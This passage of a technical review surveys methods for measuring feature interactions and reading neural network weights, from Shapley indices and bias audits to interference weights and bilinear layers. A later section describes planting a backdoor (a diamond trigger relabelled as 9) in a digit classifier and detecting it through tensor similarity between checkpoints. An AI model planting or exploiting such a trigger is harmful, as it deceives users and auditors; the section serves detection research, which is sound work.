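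Results for a third language, palindromes, fit this explanation. A symbol's partner in a palindrome depends only on its position, so new draws can't change which symbols belong together. Joint marginal draws and conditional draws both scored 1.000 for the Shapley interaction index. For a simpler method, which measures how much the output changes without the pair, joint marginal draws scored 1.000 and conditional draws 0.939. So the advantage of conditional draws on brackets is not general, and it is weak evidence that they reveal what a network computes.

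### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then studied a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that was fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows which rules this model uses, so they used parse trees as a stand-in and checked whether each word interacted strongly with its parent, the word it depends on grammatically. They kept only sentences of at most 14 tokens so they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly.

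The removal rules ranked differently here than on brackets. The Shapley interaction index scored highest, at 0.746, with a zero vector, which had been almost useless on brackets. With joint marginal draws, it scored 0.696. The simple pair-removal method with a padding token as the replacement had the highest score overall, 0.757. Integrated Hessians scored at most 0.577. Scores were lower for longer sentences, as expected when a word has more possible partners.

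Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of generalising results from small controlled tests to large models the attribution generalisation problem, and they consider it unsolved. However, a score below 1 may not mean that the attribution method is wrong. Unlike the brackets, the English sentences had no known answer, and RoBERTa may combine words in ways that a parse tree doesn't record, in which case the metric is at fault.

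### The same test on functions and fitted models

Oh's comparison of known functions with models fitted to them also helps locate errors. Oh used eight functions of eight features, including a plain sum, a product of two features, a product of three, an exclusive or, and a product that applies only when another feature exceeds 0.5. Oh then fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to 3,000 noisy samples from each.

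The benchmark also introduced a revised version of Oh's method, localized case-based feature importance (CBFI). For a pair of features, this method calculates the second difference with all other features at their actual values and averages it over background rows from the data. Precision in the table is the share of the top k pairs that are true, where k is the number of true pairs.

| Method | True function | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
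|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Shapley interaction | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Localized CBFI | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| H-statistic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.152 |

The first two methods score individual predictions. Both lose precision on fitted models, partly because the models learned false interactions. Localized CBFI loses more precision, mainly on functions with several interactions, where Oh attributes the loss to sampling noise in the method.

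The H-statistic, Friedman and Popescu's measure for a whole model, fails for another reason. When Oh averaged the other methods' scores over inputs, the true pairs ranked first in every model, so the models had learned the right interactions. The H-statistic divides the variance due to a pair's interaction by the variance of the pair's joint effect. For two irrelevant features, both variances are close to zero and noise can make the ratio large, which probably explains why the H-statistic missed the true pairs.

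In one function, one feature of the true pair had a correlation of about 0.8 with a feature outside the pair. Oh tried drawing the background rows from inputs similar to the one being explained, as a rough version of the conditional rule. Precision stayed at 1.000 on the true function but was only 0.79 for the forest and 0.84 for the boosted trees, worse than with ordinary marginal draws. This is probably because similar rows hardly change the features, which shrinks the true interaction until noise in the fitted model can outweigh it. The usual leak from the conditional rule can't be the cause, because Localized CBFI uses the same background row in all four parts of the second difference, so features that the function never combines score exactly zero.

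The sign and size of a pair's Shapley score could not distinguish substitution from switching off in the fitted models, as with the two functions that both gave a pair score of −0.25. Oh's overall accuracy across five types of behaviour was therefore only about 0.50, but it rose to between 0.88 and 0.91 when Oh also used the combined Shapley attribution of all remaining features.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, using the exclusive or of three fair coins. No pair has any effect without the third coin, yet the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a score of 1/4 or −1/4. They apply the index to the function itself, so a fitted model cannot be the cause. They also state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero, which is true only if the explanation includes the triple. If it stops at pairs,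 the scores in absolute value are 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 for Faith-Shap.

### A sensitivity of 1,952.7

An earlier version of localized CBFI had seemed far better than competing methods. In *Beyond feature attribution*, Oh (2026) fitted a random forest to data generated from x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4 plus noise. Oh defined a method's sensitivity as its average score for the interacting features divided by its average score for the additive ones.

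| Method | Interacting features | Additive features | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized CBFI | 1.1716 | 0.0006 | 1,952.7 |
| SHAP interaction values | 0.0503 | about 0.0012 | 41.9 |
| H-statistic | 0.1445 | about 0.0104 | 13.9 |

The last two values for additive features are calculated from the published ratios. The huge ratio comes from dividing by a score close to zero, 0.0006. The paper gives that score to only one significant digit, so its figures are compatible with any ratio from about 1,800 to 2,130. A perfect method would have an infinite ratio. SHAP's score for the additive features was only about twice 0.0006.

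Most of the difference is in the other column, where localized CBFI's score is 23 times SHAP's. For a simple product, both methods should average the same second difference, though their reported values may differ by a factor of two. A 23-fold gap suggests they measured different quantities. The paper describes its regression scores as changes in prediction error, which SHAP does not measure.

The published interaction formula is the negative of the usual second difference, but the paper interprets positive values as synergy. The paper's "main effect" already includes interactions, because it is the change in output when one feature changes and the others keep their actual values.

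The later benchmark reversed the comparison. On fitted models, the largest score for a pair without an interaction was 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations of the output for localized CBFI and 0.02 to 0.03 for the Shapley method. Oh also withdrew the earlier paper's finding that smoking had almost no standalone effect on predicted medical insurance charges. With the corrected method, smoking had an average importance of $8,207 and an average standalone effect of $7,776. Oh traced the mistake to a rule that recognised a standalone effect only if the feature alone matched the full model's accuracy.

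Aghilar and colleagues report that their method recovers up to 411 times the signal of pair scores. The same caution applies here, because any such ratio will be large when an index correctly scores pairs near zero.

### Planted interactions in audits of language models

Some false interactions come from the statistical test applied to a model's answers. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of how language models treat people with two marginalised identities. Many flag a group if the model's answers about it lie farther from a reference than its answers about either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above the reference on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above it on depression. If these effects add, the model's answers about Muslim women lie 5 points from the reference in straight-line distance, and the audit flags the group even though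 the two identities don't interact.

To measure the error, Rahul and colleagues had models answer 82 questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian personas with six identity attributes. They used these answers to build 150 datasets that preserved the effect of each attribute but contained no interactions, and tested 738 pairs of identities in each dataset. They then added interactions of known size and counted how many each test found.

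| Criterion | What the comparison data preserve | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farther away than either identity alone | No effect of identity | 66.1 | 48% |
| Farther away than either identity alone | Effects of single identities | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the sum of single effects | Effects of single identities | 0.09 | 84% |

The design separates the fault in the comparison data from the fault in the criterion. In the first row, the comparison data come from shuffling identities among personas, which destroys single effects along with interactions, so the test detects any influence of identity. Better comparison data remove nearly all the false flags, but the missed interactions remain because the criterion measures the wrong distance. When the researchers planted modest interactions at right angles to the single effects, the usual criterion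 detected none of them, while the distance from the sum detected 53 percent.

When a single questionnaire item accounted for the whole interaction, the new measure detected only 53 percent of cases, while separate regressions for each item detected 97 percent. However, almost half of the flags from those regressions were false.

Rounding answers to a four-point or five-point scale created interactions even when the researchers had planted none. In an average dataset, the effects of about 3 of the 738 pairs differed noticeably from the sum of their single effects. These interactions are real on the rounded scale, much as a probability can have an interaction that its logit lacks. The new test flagged at least one pair in 20 percent of the rounded datasets, and the published alternatives did so in at least 73 percent.

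In the answers of 13 open models, the new test flagged an average of 3.0 percent of pairs and the usual test flagged 7.1 percent, with little overlap. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation stood out in every model. Changing only the identity labels in otherwise identical personas reproduced it in all 13. This experiment is better evidence about the models than the planted interactions are, because Rahul and colleagues added those to the answers rather than to anything a model had learned.

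### Attention weights and gene regulation

Single-cell foundation models are transformers trained on gene activity from millions of cells. Their attention weights determine how much the model draws on one gene when it processes another, and biologists have used strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this interpretation against experiments that suppress one gene in real cells and record which other genes change in activity.

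The measure is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks an affected gene above an unaffected one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 280 experiments on a leukaemia cell line, attention in the model Geneformer scored 0.704, and the correlation between the two genes' activity scored 0.703. The variance of the second gene alone scored about 0.88. Three such single-gene statistics together scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

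In retinal cells, attention scored 0.748 and correlation scored 0.658, but single-gene statistics scored 0.942, and adding attention raised that score by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov concludes that attention did better than correlation because it was a better proxy for properties of single genes. Comparing attention only with correlation would have suggested that attention reflected gene regulation.

These results use biology as the standard, so they test whether attributions are true to the data. Kendiukhov also tested what the model itself relies on by disabling attention heads, the units that compute attention. Disabling the heads that best matched known regulation, up to 50 of the 324, made no significant difference to the benchmark score, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Yet disabling the best-matching heads changed the model's own outputs 23 times as much as disabling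 random heads did, so the model evidently uses them for something the benchmark doesn't measure.

Some of the other null results may have been inevitable. The undisturbed score of 0.704 matches the score for attention in layer 13. If the experiment scored that layer throughout, disabling heads in layer 14 could not have changed the result, because later layers don't feed back into earlier ones.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a case in which the same procedure recovers known regulatory pairs. Without one, the experiments can't show whether the model failed to learn regulation, stores it outside attention, or uses it in a way the test can't detect.

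## Whether the weights show what the model does on real inputs

A coefficient read from the weights can be exactly right and still make no difference to any prediction on real data. Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data. Then x1·x2 and x1² agree on every input, and so does every function of the form

a·x1² + b·x1·x2 + c·x2², with a + b + c = 1

The model would be equally accurate on this data with an interaction coefficient b of 1, 0 or −5 (the last with a = c = 3), so something else in the training process determines b. For example, a penalty on the squared entries of the interaction matrix Q favours (x1 + x2)²/4, where b is 1/2.

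Perturbing the inputs has the same problem. With a baseline of zero, the second difference at (1, 1) is 1 for x1·x2 and 0 for x1², but calculating it requires running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The conditional rule uses only inputs that do occur, so it gives both functions the same score. The objection therefore applies to any method that can tell the two functions apart.

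A milder version of the objection is that many sets of weights can compute the same function. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks that raise each weighted sum to a power. Reordering the hidden units, or rescaling one and compensating in the next layer, never changes the function. If the layers never get wider, almost every such network has only finitely many other sets of weights that compute the same function, apart from those changes (when the power is 2, the network also needs at least two outputs). But a network with one more hidden unit than it needs has infinitely many.

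In one of their examples, two networks both output (x1² + x2²)² and (x1² − x2²)². The first squares x1 and x2, adds and subtracts the squares, and squares the results. The second starts by squaring x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and one of its hidden values is 2·x1·x2, so someone who read the hidden values would find a product of x1 and x2 only in the second network. The interaction matrix and its higher-degree version avoid this ambiguity because they describe the whole function. They can't remove the ambiguity between x1·x2 and x1², which are different functions.

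### Interactions that the data cannot determine

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, ask when an interaction in a fitted model is a property of the data. Their model, G-NAVAR, forecasts one time series from the recent values of others:

forecast = constant + Σ f_j(x_j) · Π g_jk(x_k), with the sum over sources j and the product over the modulators k of each source

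Each f_j is the effect of one source. Each gate g_jk is a positive function with an average of 1 that scales this effect up or down depending on another variable, the modulator. If nitrogen dioxide affects ozone more on hot days, for example, the gate for temperature should vary.

Kuskova and colleagues prove that the data determine the gates if the sources' contributions can be separated and the modulators' values fill a region of full dimension. Without the second condition, this can fail. Suppose one modulator x_l always equals α times another, x_k, and their gates are proportional to e^(a·x_k) and e^(b·x_l). The product of the gates is then proportional to

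e^((a + α·b)·x_k)

so any a and b with the same value of a + α·b give the same forecasts. If α is 1, the choice a = 1, b = 0 credits all the modulation to x_k, and a = 0, b = 1 credits it all to x_l. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Even the order of an interaction can be undetermined, because x1·x2·x3 equals x1²·x2 when x3 always equals x1.

Real variables are rarely exact copies, so Kuskova and colleagues measure how close they come with the effective rank:

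r_eff = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the candidate modulators' recent values. For two variables with equal variance, correlation ρ and one recent value each, the formula gives 2/(1 + ρ²). This equals 2 at ρ = 0, about 1.1 at ρ = 0.9 and 1 at ρ = 1. A researcher can calculate it before training anything.

A high effective rank doesn't guarantee success, as Kuskova and colleagues acknowledge. Let x1 be standard normal and let x2 = (x1² − 1)/√2. They are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 2, the maximum. But all the data lie on a curve, so x1·x2 equals (x1³ − x1)/√2, a function of x1 alone. A low value can also mislead if the variables have different scales. Two independent variables with variances of 1 and 100 have an effective rank of only 1.02.

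The second check comes after training. Kuskova and colleagues fit the model twice from different random seeds and compare the highest-ranked modulators. If the two fits disagree, neither result is reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, as it is in Gao and Sun's replication test.

They first tested the approach on simulated data with two known modulators. None of five runs identified both with 1,000 time steps, four did with 5,000, and all five did with 25,000 or more. They then made the two modulators increasingly correlated, using 25,000 steps and ten runs at each level of correlation. The number of runs that identified both was erratic at intermediate correlations and fell to 0 of 10 at 0.99 and 1.

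### Air quality, development and stock markets

Kuskova and colleagues then tried three real datasets. For each effect, they took a likely modulator from textbooks or earlier research and checked whether it ranked first. For stock markets, they predicted that the results would be unreliable.

| Data | Effect studied | Hypothesised modulator | Effective rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | nitrogen dioxide on ozone | temperature | 4.0 to 4.1 | ranked first at all four sites |
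| Beijing air quality | fine particles on coarser ones | wind speed | about 3 or lower | never ranked first |
| Development indicators | resource income on economic growth | investment | 4.47 | the two fits disagreed |
| Stock market volatility | one market on another | the S&P 500 | 1.5 to 2.0 | first in 5 of 12 cases |

The ozone result is the most convincing because it matches textbook chemistry and recurs at four sites. The wind result is harder to interpret. Dew point ranked first at three of the four sites, more often than we would expect if the choice were arbitrary, and nobody has shown that wind speed was the right answer.

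In the development data, one fit ranked investment first and the other ranked trade openness first. A model without interactions also forecast better, with an error of 1.19 against 1.26. The paper reports an effective rank of 4.47 out of a maximum of 4. The formula doesn't allow this, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong, but the disagreement between the fits doesn't depend on the effective rank.

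Volatility is strongly correlated across stock markets, with correlations of up to 0.94, and the two fits agreed on the top modulator only 44 percent of the time. Yet within each fit, the top modulator scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up. Kuskova and colleagues call such a model "confidently arbitrary". A wide margin within one model is therefore no evidence that the interaction is present in the data.

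The readings of both models can still be correct. If one volatility model scales an effect by French volatility and another scales it by American volatility, an exact reading should include that difference, because the two models would give different forecasts if those markets diverged. Kuskova and colleagues' result limits what we can learn about stock markets from a fitted interaction. It also means that part of a model's structure may be left over from its random starting point, with no effect on the forecasts anyone has seen.

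### Connections that come from sharing space

Collinear data is one source of such structure. Another is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so they overlap.

Three features can share a two-dimensional space with their directions 120 degrees apart. If the network only has to copy each feature to its own output, the weight from each feature is 1 to its own output and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, to each of the other two. When only the first feature is on, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the copy is perfect. When the first two are on, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. If features rarely occur together, the network loses little accuracy by fitting three of them into two dimensions. But someone reading the weights would conclude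 that every feature suppresses the others.

The same thing happens to products. Suppose a bilinear layer computes (p·x)(q·x), where p and q are the directions of two features, and a third feature's direction r overlaps with p by 0.2 but not with q. If the three features have strengths a, b and d, the output is

(a + 0.2·d)·b = a·b + 0.2·d·b

The interaction matrix correctly contains an interaction between the second and third features that is a fifth as large as the intended one. If those two features never occur together, this interaction never affects the output.

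Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and describe them as real connections in the model that are "essentially noise". They consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between the actual weights and those the model would have if it had enough room. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't make the model's predictions worse.

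In one of Olah and colleagues' toy models, 100 features share 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. This is the same instability as in the volatility data. In a more complicated toy model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. These results come from an informal note that Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat as preliminary.

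### "IN" followed by "utions"

Better evidence comes from a trained language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its weight matrices to get the direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. These connections, about 331 million in total, all pass through a space of 256 dimensions.

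The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. Its helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, the effectiveness is

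½ · w² · E[s² · p · (1 − p)]

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. The average runs over real text. If the token is never plausible when the source is active, p stays near zero and even a large weight has almost no effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

The size of a weight was generally a poor guide to how helpful it was. One exception was a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were very helpful. The most effective weights were a better guide, since in each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

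Turner and colleagues then removed connections, starting with the least effective. The loss started at about 3.4. Removing 70 percent of the connections raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07, so most connections barely matter on real text. The remaining connections were still far from readable. In a random sample, almost half of the connections had a positive average helpfulness, and keeping all such connections would leave more to interpret than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better filter.

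Most of these connections run from one unit to one output, so they are not interactions between features. The exception is the part of attention that multiplies a property of one token by a property of another. Turner and colleagues report the same general patterns there, but those weights were less effective overall.

### Accurate imitations with a different mechanism

The internal features in that experiment came from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own features active. We can learn about the original layer from the transcoder's weights only if the two work in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple case where a transcoder and the original layer work differently.

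The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5 percent of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that switches on for this input and produces the right output, although the original layer treats the input like any other. It memorised the input because training penalised active features, and memorising required one active feature instead of three.

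In the original layer, no two inputs interact. The extra feature computes something close to

ReLU(λ·(x1 + x2 + x3) − threshold)

which is an interaction among x1, x2 and x3. An exact reading of the transcoder would report it, and it would be false of the layer that the transcoder imitates.

To address this, Olah compares derivatives as well as outputs. In the original layer, changing x1 affects only the first output, but the memorised feature makes the first output depend on x2 and x3 too. Penalising differences in the derivatives largely removed the extra feature, although some other features were still slightly distorted. In a real network, superposition would add interference to the derivatives, so Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable.

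*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports another case, in a toy model of logical operations with a known mechanism. Transcoders that span several layers replaced the model's chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori presents evidence that even in transformers trained to have few nonzero weights, the small circuits extracted may not match the models' actual computations.

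These failures occur when researchers study a copy or an extract of a model. A bilinear layer can be studied directly, because its interaction matrix defines the function the layer computes. But the same objection applies if a researcher trains a bilinear layer to imitate another network and then analyzes that layer instead of the network.

### When unused structure starts to matter

The reply to the main objection is that whether interference weights matter depends on the data. An attacker can choose inputs that ordinary users would never produce, and interference weights may be one of the things attackers exploit. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, present four lines of evidence that superposition contributes to, and may even be the main cause of, adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network. Stevinson,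 Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that overlapping features create arrangements that attackers can exploit. The masks that Pearce and colleagues built from rarely used edge pixels demonstrate the same risk on a small scale.

Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when asking whether a model has the goals its developers intended, though they are not fully convinced. Ignoring these weights would be a mistake when asking how robust a model is to attack.

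Backdoors are the clearest case, because an attacker designs them to stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether weights can reveal one. They trained a network with one bilinear layer to read house numbers in photographs, then continued training with a small black diamond added to 10 percent of the images, all relabelled as 9. The diamond then made the network answer 9 in 96 percent of cases. Accuracy on clean test images was 81 percent, compared with 83 to 85 percent for the same design without a backdoor.

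They compared versions of the network saved during training using tensor similarity, a cosine similarity between the functions that two sets of weights compute. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. They then measured how sharply the backdoor separated earlier versions from later ones by taking the average similarity between versions in the same group and subtracting the average similarity between versions in different groups.

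| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |

The weights showed a change that was barely detectable with clean images, and the change was concentrated in the digit under attack. Outputs on poisoned images showed it most clearly, but obtaining them requires knowing the trigger. An auditor who didn't know which digit was affected would have to check all ten.

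The test requires earlier versions of the model for comparison, which makes it easier than finding a backdoor in an unfamiliar model. It shows that something changed, but not what the trigger looks like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are stronger evidence for detecting a backdoor than for identifying the components responsible.

Ordinary further training also changes weights, so part of the 0.24 might be unrelated to the backdoor. A second experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues makes this less likely. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and added the others one at a time. They then continued training on all ten digits, then without 9, and then with 9 again. The similarity for digit 9 grouped the stages by whether the training data included 9, and further training on the same digits left the network in the same group.

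They found gradual changes too. A network learning to add numbers modulo 113 first memorised its training examples and later jumped from chance to perfect accuracy on new ones. Tensor similarity showed that the network's function was still reorganising after the jump. In a two-layer language model, tensor similarity separated several phases of training, while the other measures distinguished little beyond the earliest versions of the model.

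### A Gaussian is also a choice of inputs

Tensor similarity uses no dataset, but it does assume an input distribution. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it so that it equals the similarity of two networks' outputs averaged over independent, normally distributed inputs with mean zero and variance one. For two quadratic functions xᵀAx and xᵀBx with symmetric matrices, the average product of the outputs is

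2 · Σ A_ij·B_ij + (Σ A_ii) · (Σ B_ii)

and dividing by the corresponding sizes of the two functions gives the similarity. For x1·x2 and x1², both terms are zero, so the similarity is 0. On data where x2 always equals x1, the outputs are identical and their similarity is 1. If the two inputs are instead normal with correlation ρ, the similarity is

√3·ρ / √(1 + 2ρ²)

which is already 0.96 at ρ = 0.9. The functions have not changed, only the inputs over which we compare them.

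The choice of input distribution affects how different two networks appear, but not whether they compute the same function, as long as the distribution covers every direction of the input space. Independent normal inputs look like static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Weighting all directions equally helps find a backdoor because it includes patterns that photographs rarely contain. For the same reason, it may give a large difference between two networks that behave alike on every photograph.

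Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how much this matters on a toy task, finding the second-largest of four numbers. They trained networks on nine input distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, which matches the situation the objection describes. In that distribution the last number was always −10, so the network learned never to choose it and many of its weights had no influence on the result. The eight high correlations are less informative than they look, because the networks reached only about 50 percent accuracy or less on six of the distributions. Their accuracy was limited because a single bilinear layer without biases can't distinguish an input from its negative.

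### What each side has to concede

People who read weights have to concede that a large coefficient is no evidence of a large effect in use. For a pair of features in a bilinear layer, the term 2·Q_ij·x_i·x_j has an average square of

4 · Q_ij² · E[x_i²·x_j²]

The first part comes from the weights, but the second can only come from data, and it is zero if the two features are never active together. A claim about what a model does on real inputs requires both parts. A claim about the process that generated the data requires further evidence, such as agreement between separately trained models.

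A small data term describes only the inputs that someone has collected. A backdoor that depends on a rare pair of features would have a large coefficient and a data term near zero, so critics who discard such pairs as noise would discard the evidence of the backdoor.

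## Whether exact reading extends to ordinary networks

Many open-weight language models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, use layers that are almost bilinear. A SwiGLU layer differs only in first passing one of the two linear maps, the gate, through a curve called swish:

swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx, where swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Without Swish, the interaction matrix would describe the layer exactly.

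### What one curve does to one unit

Take a hidden unit with five features in the gate and a sixth outside it:

swish(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5) · x6

When every feature is 1 and the baseline is zero, only sets that contain x6 and at least one gate feature have a nonzero Möbius coefficient.

| Order of the set | Number of such sets | Coefficient of each | Coefficient without swish |
|---|---|---|---|
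| 2 | 5 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.299 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.234 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.057 | 0 |

The unit has interactions of every order up to six, and a gate that reads 500 features would have them up to order 501. The higher orders are not negligible, because the ten three-way terms add up to 2.99, not much less than the 3.66 from the five pairs.

A longer polynomial doesn't solve the problem. The power series of swish begins

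z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + z⁶/480 − …

and converges only for z between −π and π, so no list of coefficients covers all inputs. The strength of a pair also varies. The second derivative for x1 and x6 is the slope of swish, which ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1 depending on the sum in the gate.

### Attention and normalisation

Softmax attention, the usual kind, gives each token a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The weight on one token therefore depends on the scores of all the others and isn't a polynomial function of the scores.

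Normalisation is a milder obstacle. It divides a vector by a measure of its own size, which also makes every output depend on every input. If r is the root mean square of the entries of x, and a bilinear layer without biases follows the division by r, the output is xᵀQx / r². The weights still fix the relative sizes of the pair terms' coefficients, and only the common factor 1/r² depends on the input. This no longer holds across several layers, because transformers also add the undivided x back in.

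*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole transformer exactly, but only for one input at a time. It writes the model as a linear map whose entries depend on the input. Computing those entries requires running the model and recording its attention weights, the variances used in normalisation, and a multiplier φ(z)/z for each activation function φ.

This map reproduces the output but contains no interaction terms. For the ReLU unit max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) at (1, 1, 1), the multiplier is 1, so the map is the sum x1 + x2 + x3 − 2, although x1 and x2 interact there.

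### Training multiplicative models instead

One response is to build models without these obstacles. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace softmax attention with two linear attention patterns, multiplied element by element. Each pattern uses the input twice and the values use it once, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5 in the input.

In 2026 a co-author of their paper trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text to test how much bilinear components hurt performance. The models combined either SwiGLU or bilinear layers with either softmax or bilinear attention. Switching to bilinear layers made almost no difference, while switching to bilinear attention made performance slightly worse. The model that used both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4 percent more data to reach the same loss.

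The researcher's own estimate of the true difference was much wider, from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better. Bilinear attention added about 10 percent more parameters, and the comparison did not account for the faster code available for softmax. In runs with smaller models, the multiplicative versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings suited softmax. But the computation needed for bilinear attention can grow in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for softmax attention it grows with the square of the length. With attention heads of size 128, bilinear attention would need less computation beyond about 16,000 tokens.

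The 500-million-parameter models also normalised the vectors that determine attention, so even their weights did not give a complete polynomial.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for bilinear layers alone. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, SwiGLU needed about 6 percent less data than a bilinear layer to reach the same loss, but with equal training time the two performed almost equally well.

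They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They used a version of swish with an adjustable parameter, z / (1 + e^(−βz)), which is ordinary swish at β = 1 and the straight line z/2 at β = 0, and lowered β to zero while fine-tuning on 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was shrinking. The converted layers are bilinear, but fine-tuning also changed their weights, so reading them describes the converted model, not the original TinyLlama.

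Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multiplicative models are worth using as test beds even if they never match standard ones. The argument is strongest for researchers who already study small models, since they give up little performance and can analyze the model with exact algebra. A bilinear layer also resembles SwiGLU more closely than a ReLU layer does, because the output of both can change more steeply as the input grows, while a ReLU layer has a fixed maximum slope. Findings about attention may transfer less well, because bilinear attention tends to spread its weight over more tokens.

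Exact algebra has not made these models easy to understand. The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter models reports not yet being able to interpret even a multiplicative transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

### A gate designed to keep the weights readable

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, keep a gate but choose a different curve, which they call Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS). With their settings it is

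σ(z) = (z − 0.01·sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5·|z|)

where sgn(z) is the sign of z. They trained small image classifiers and a four-layer language model with several gates.

| Gate | Digits, accuracy | Clothing, accuracy | Children's stories, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 97.8% | 84.6% | 1.907 |
| SQS | 97.9% | 86.2% | 1.902 |
| Swish | 97.8% | 86.8% | 1.904 |

Only the clothing images show a clear gap, and there SQS recovers most of what the bilinear layer loses.

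To test readability, Abohwo and Mosen calculated interaction matrices from W and V as if the gate were absent. The leading eigenvectors resembled digits and clothing. Their cosine similarity with a bilinear model's eigenvectors was above 0.95, and the similarity for less important eigenvectors never fell below 0.5.

This shows that the two kinds of network learn similar weights, but not that the matrix describes what the SQS network computes. The SQS curve flattens quickly. An input of 1 gives 0.66, an input of 10 gives 1.67, and no input gives more than 2. In the unit σ(x1 + x2)·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the three-way coefficient is about −0.33 with SQS, 0.30 with swish, and zero for a bilinear unit. By this measure, SQS is no closer to bilinear than swish. The paper gives no eigenvector comparison for swish, so we can't tell whether SQS preserved the patterns or whether any gated layer trained on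 these images would have them.

### Replacing a trained layer with a polynomial

A polynomial can approximate an ordinary layer that already exists. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg derive the polynomial with the smallest average squared error over normally distributed inputs. They calculate its coefficients from the layer's weights and the inputs' means and covariances, without running the layer on data.

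The small unit swish(x1 + x2)·x3 shows what such a fit gives. If the three inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the best quadratic is

0.36·x3 + 0.5·x1·x3 + 0.5·x2·x3

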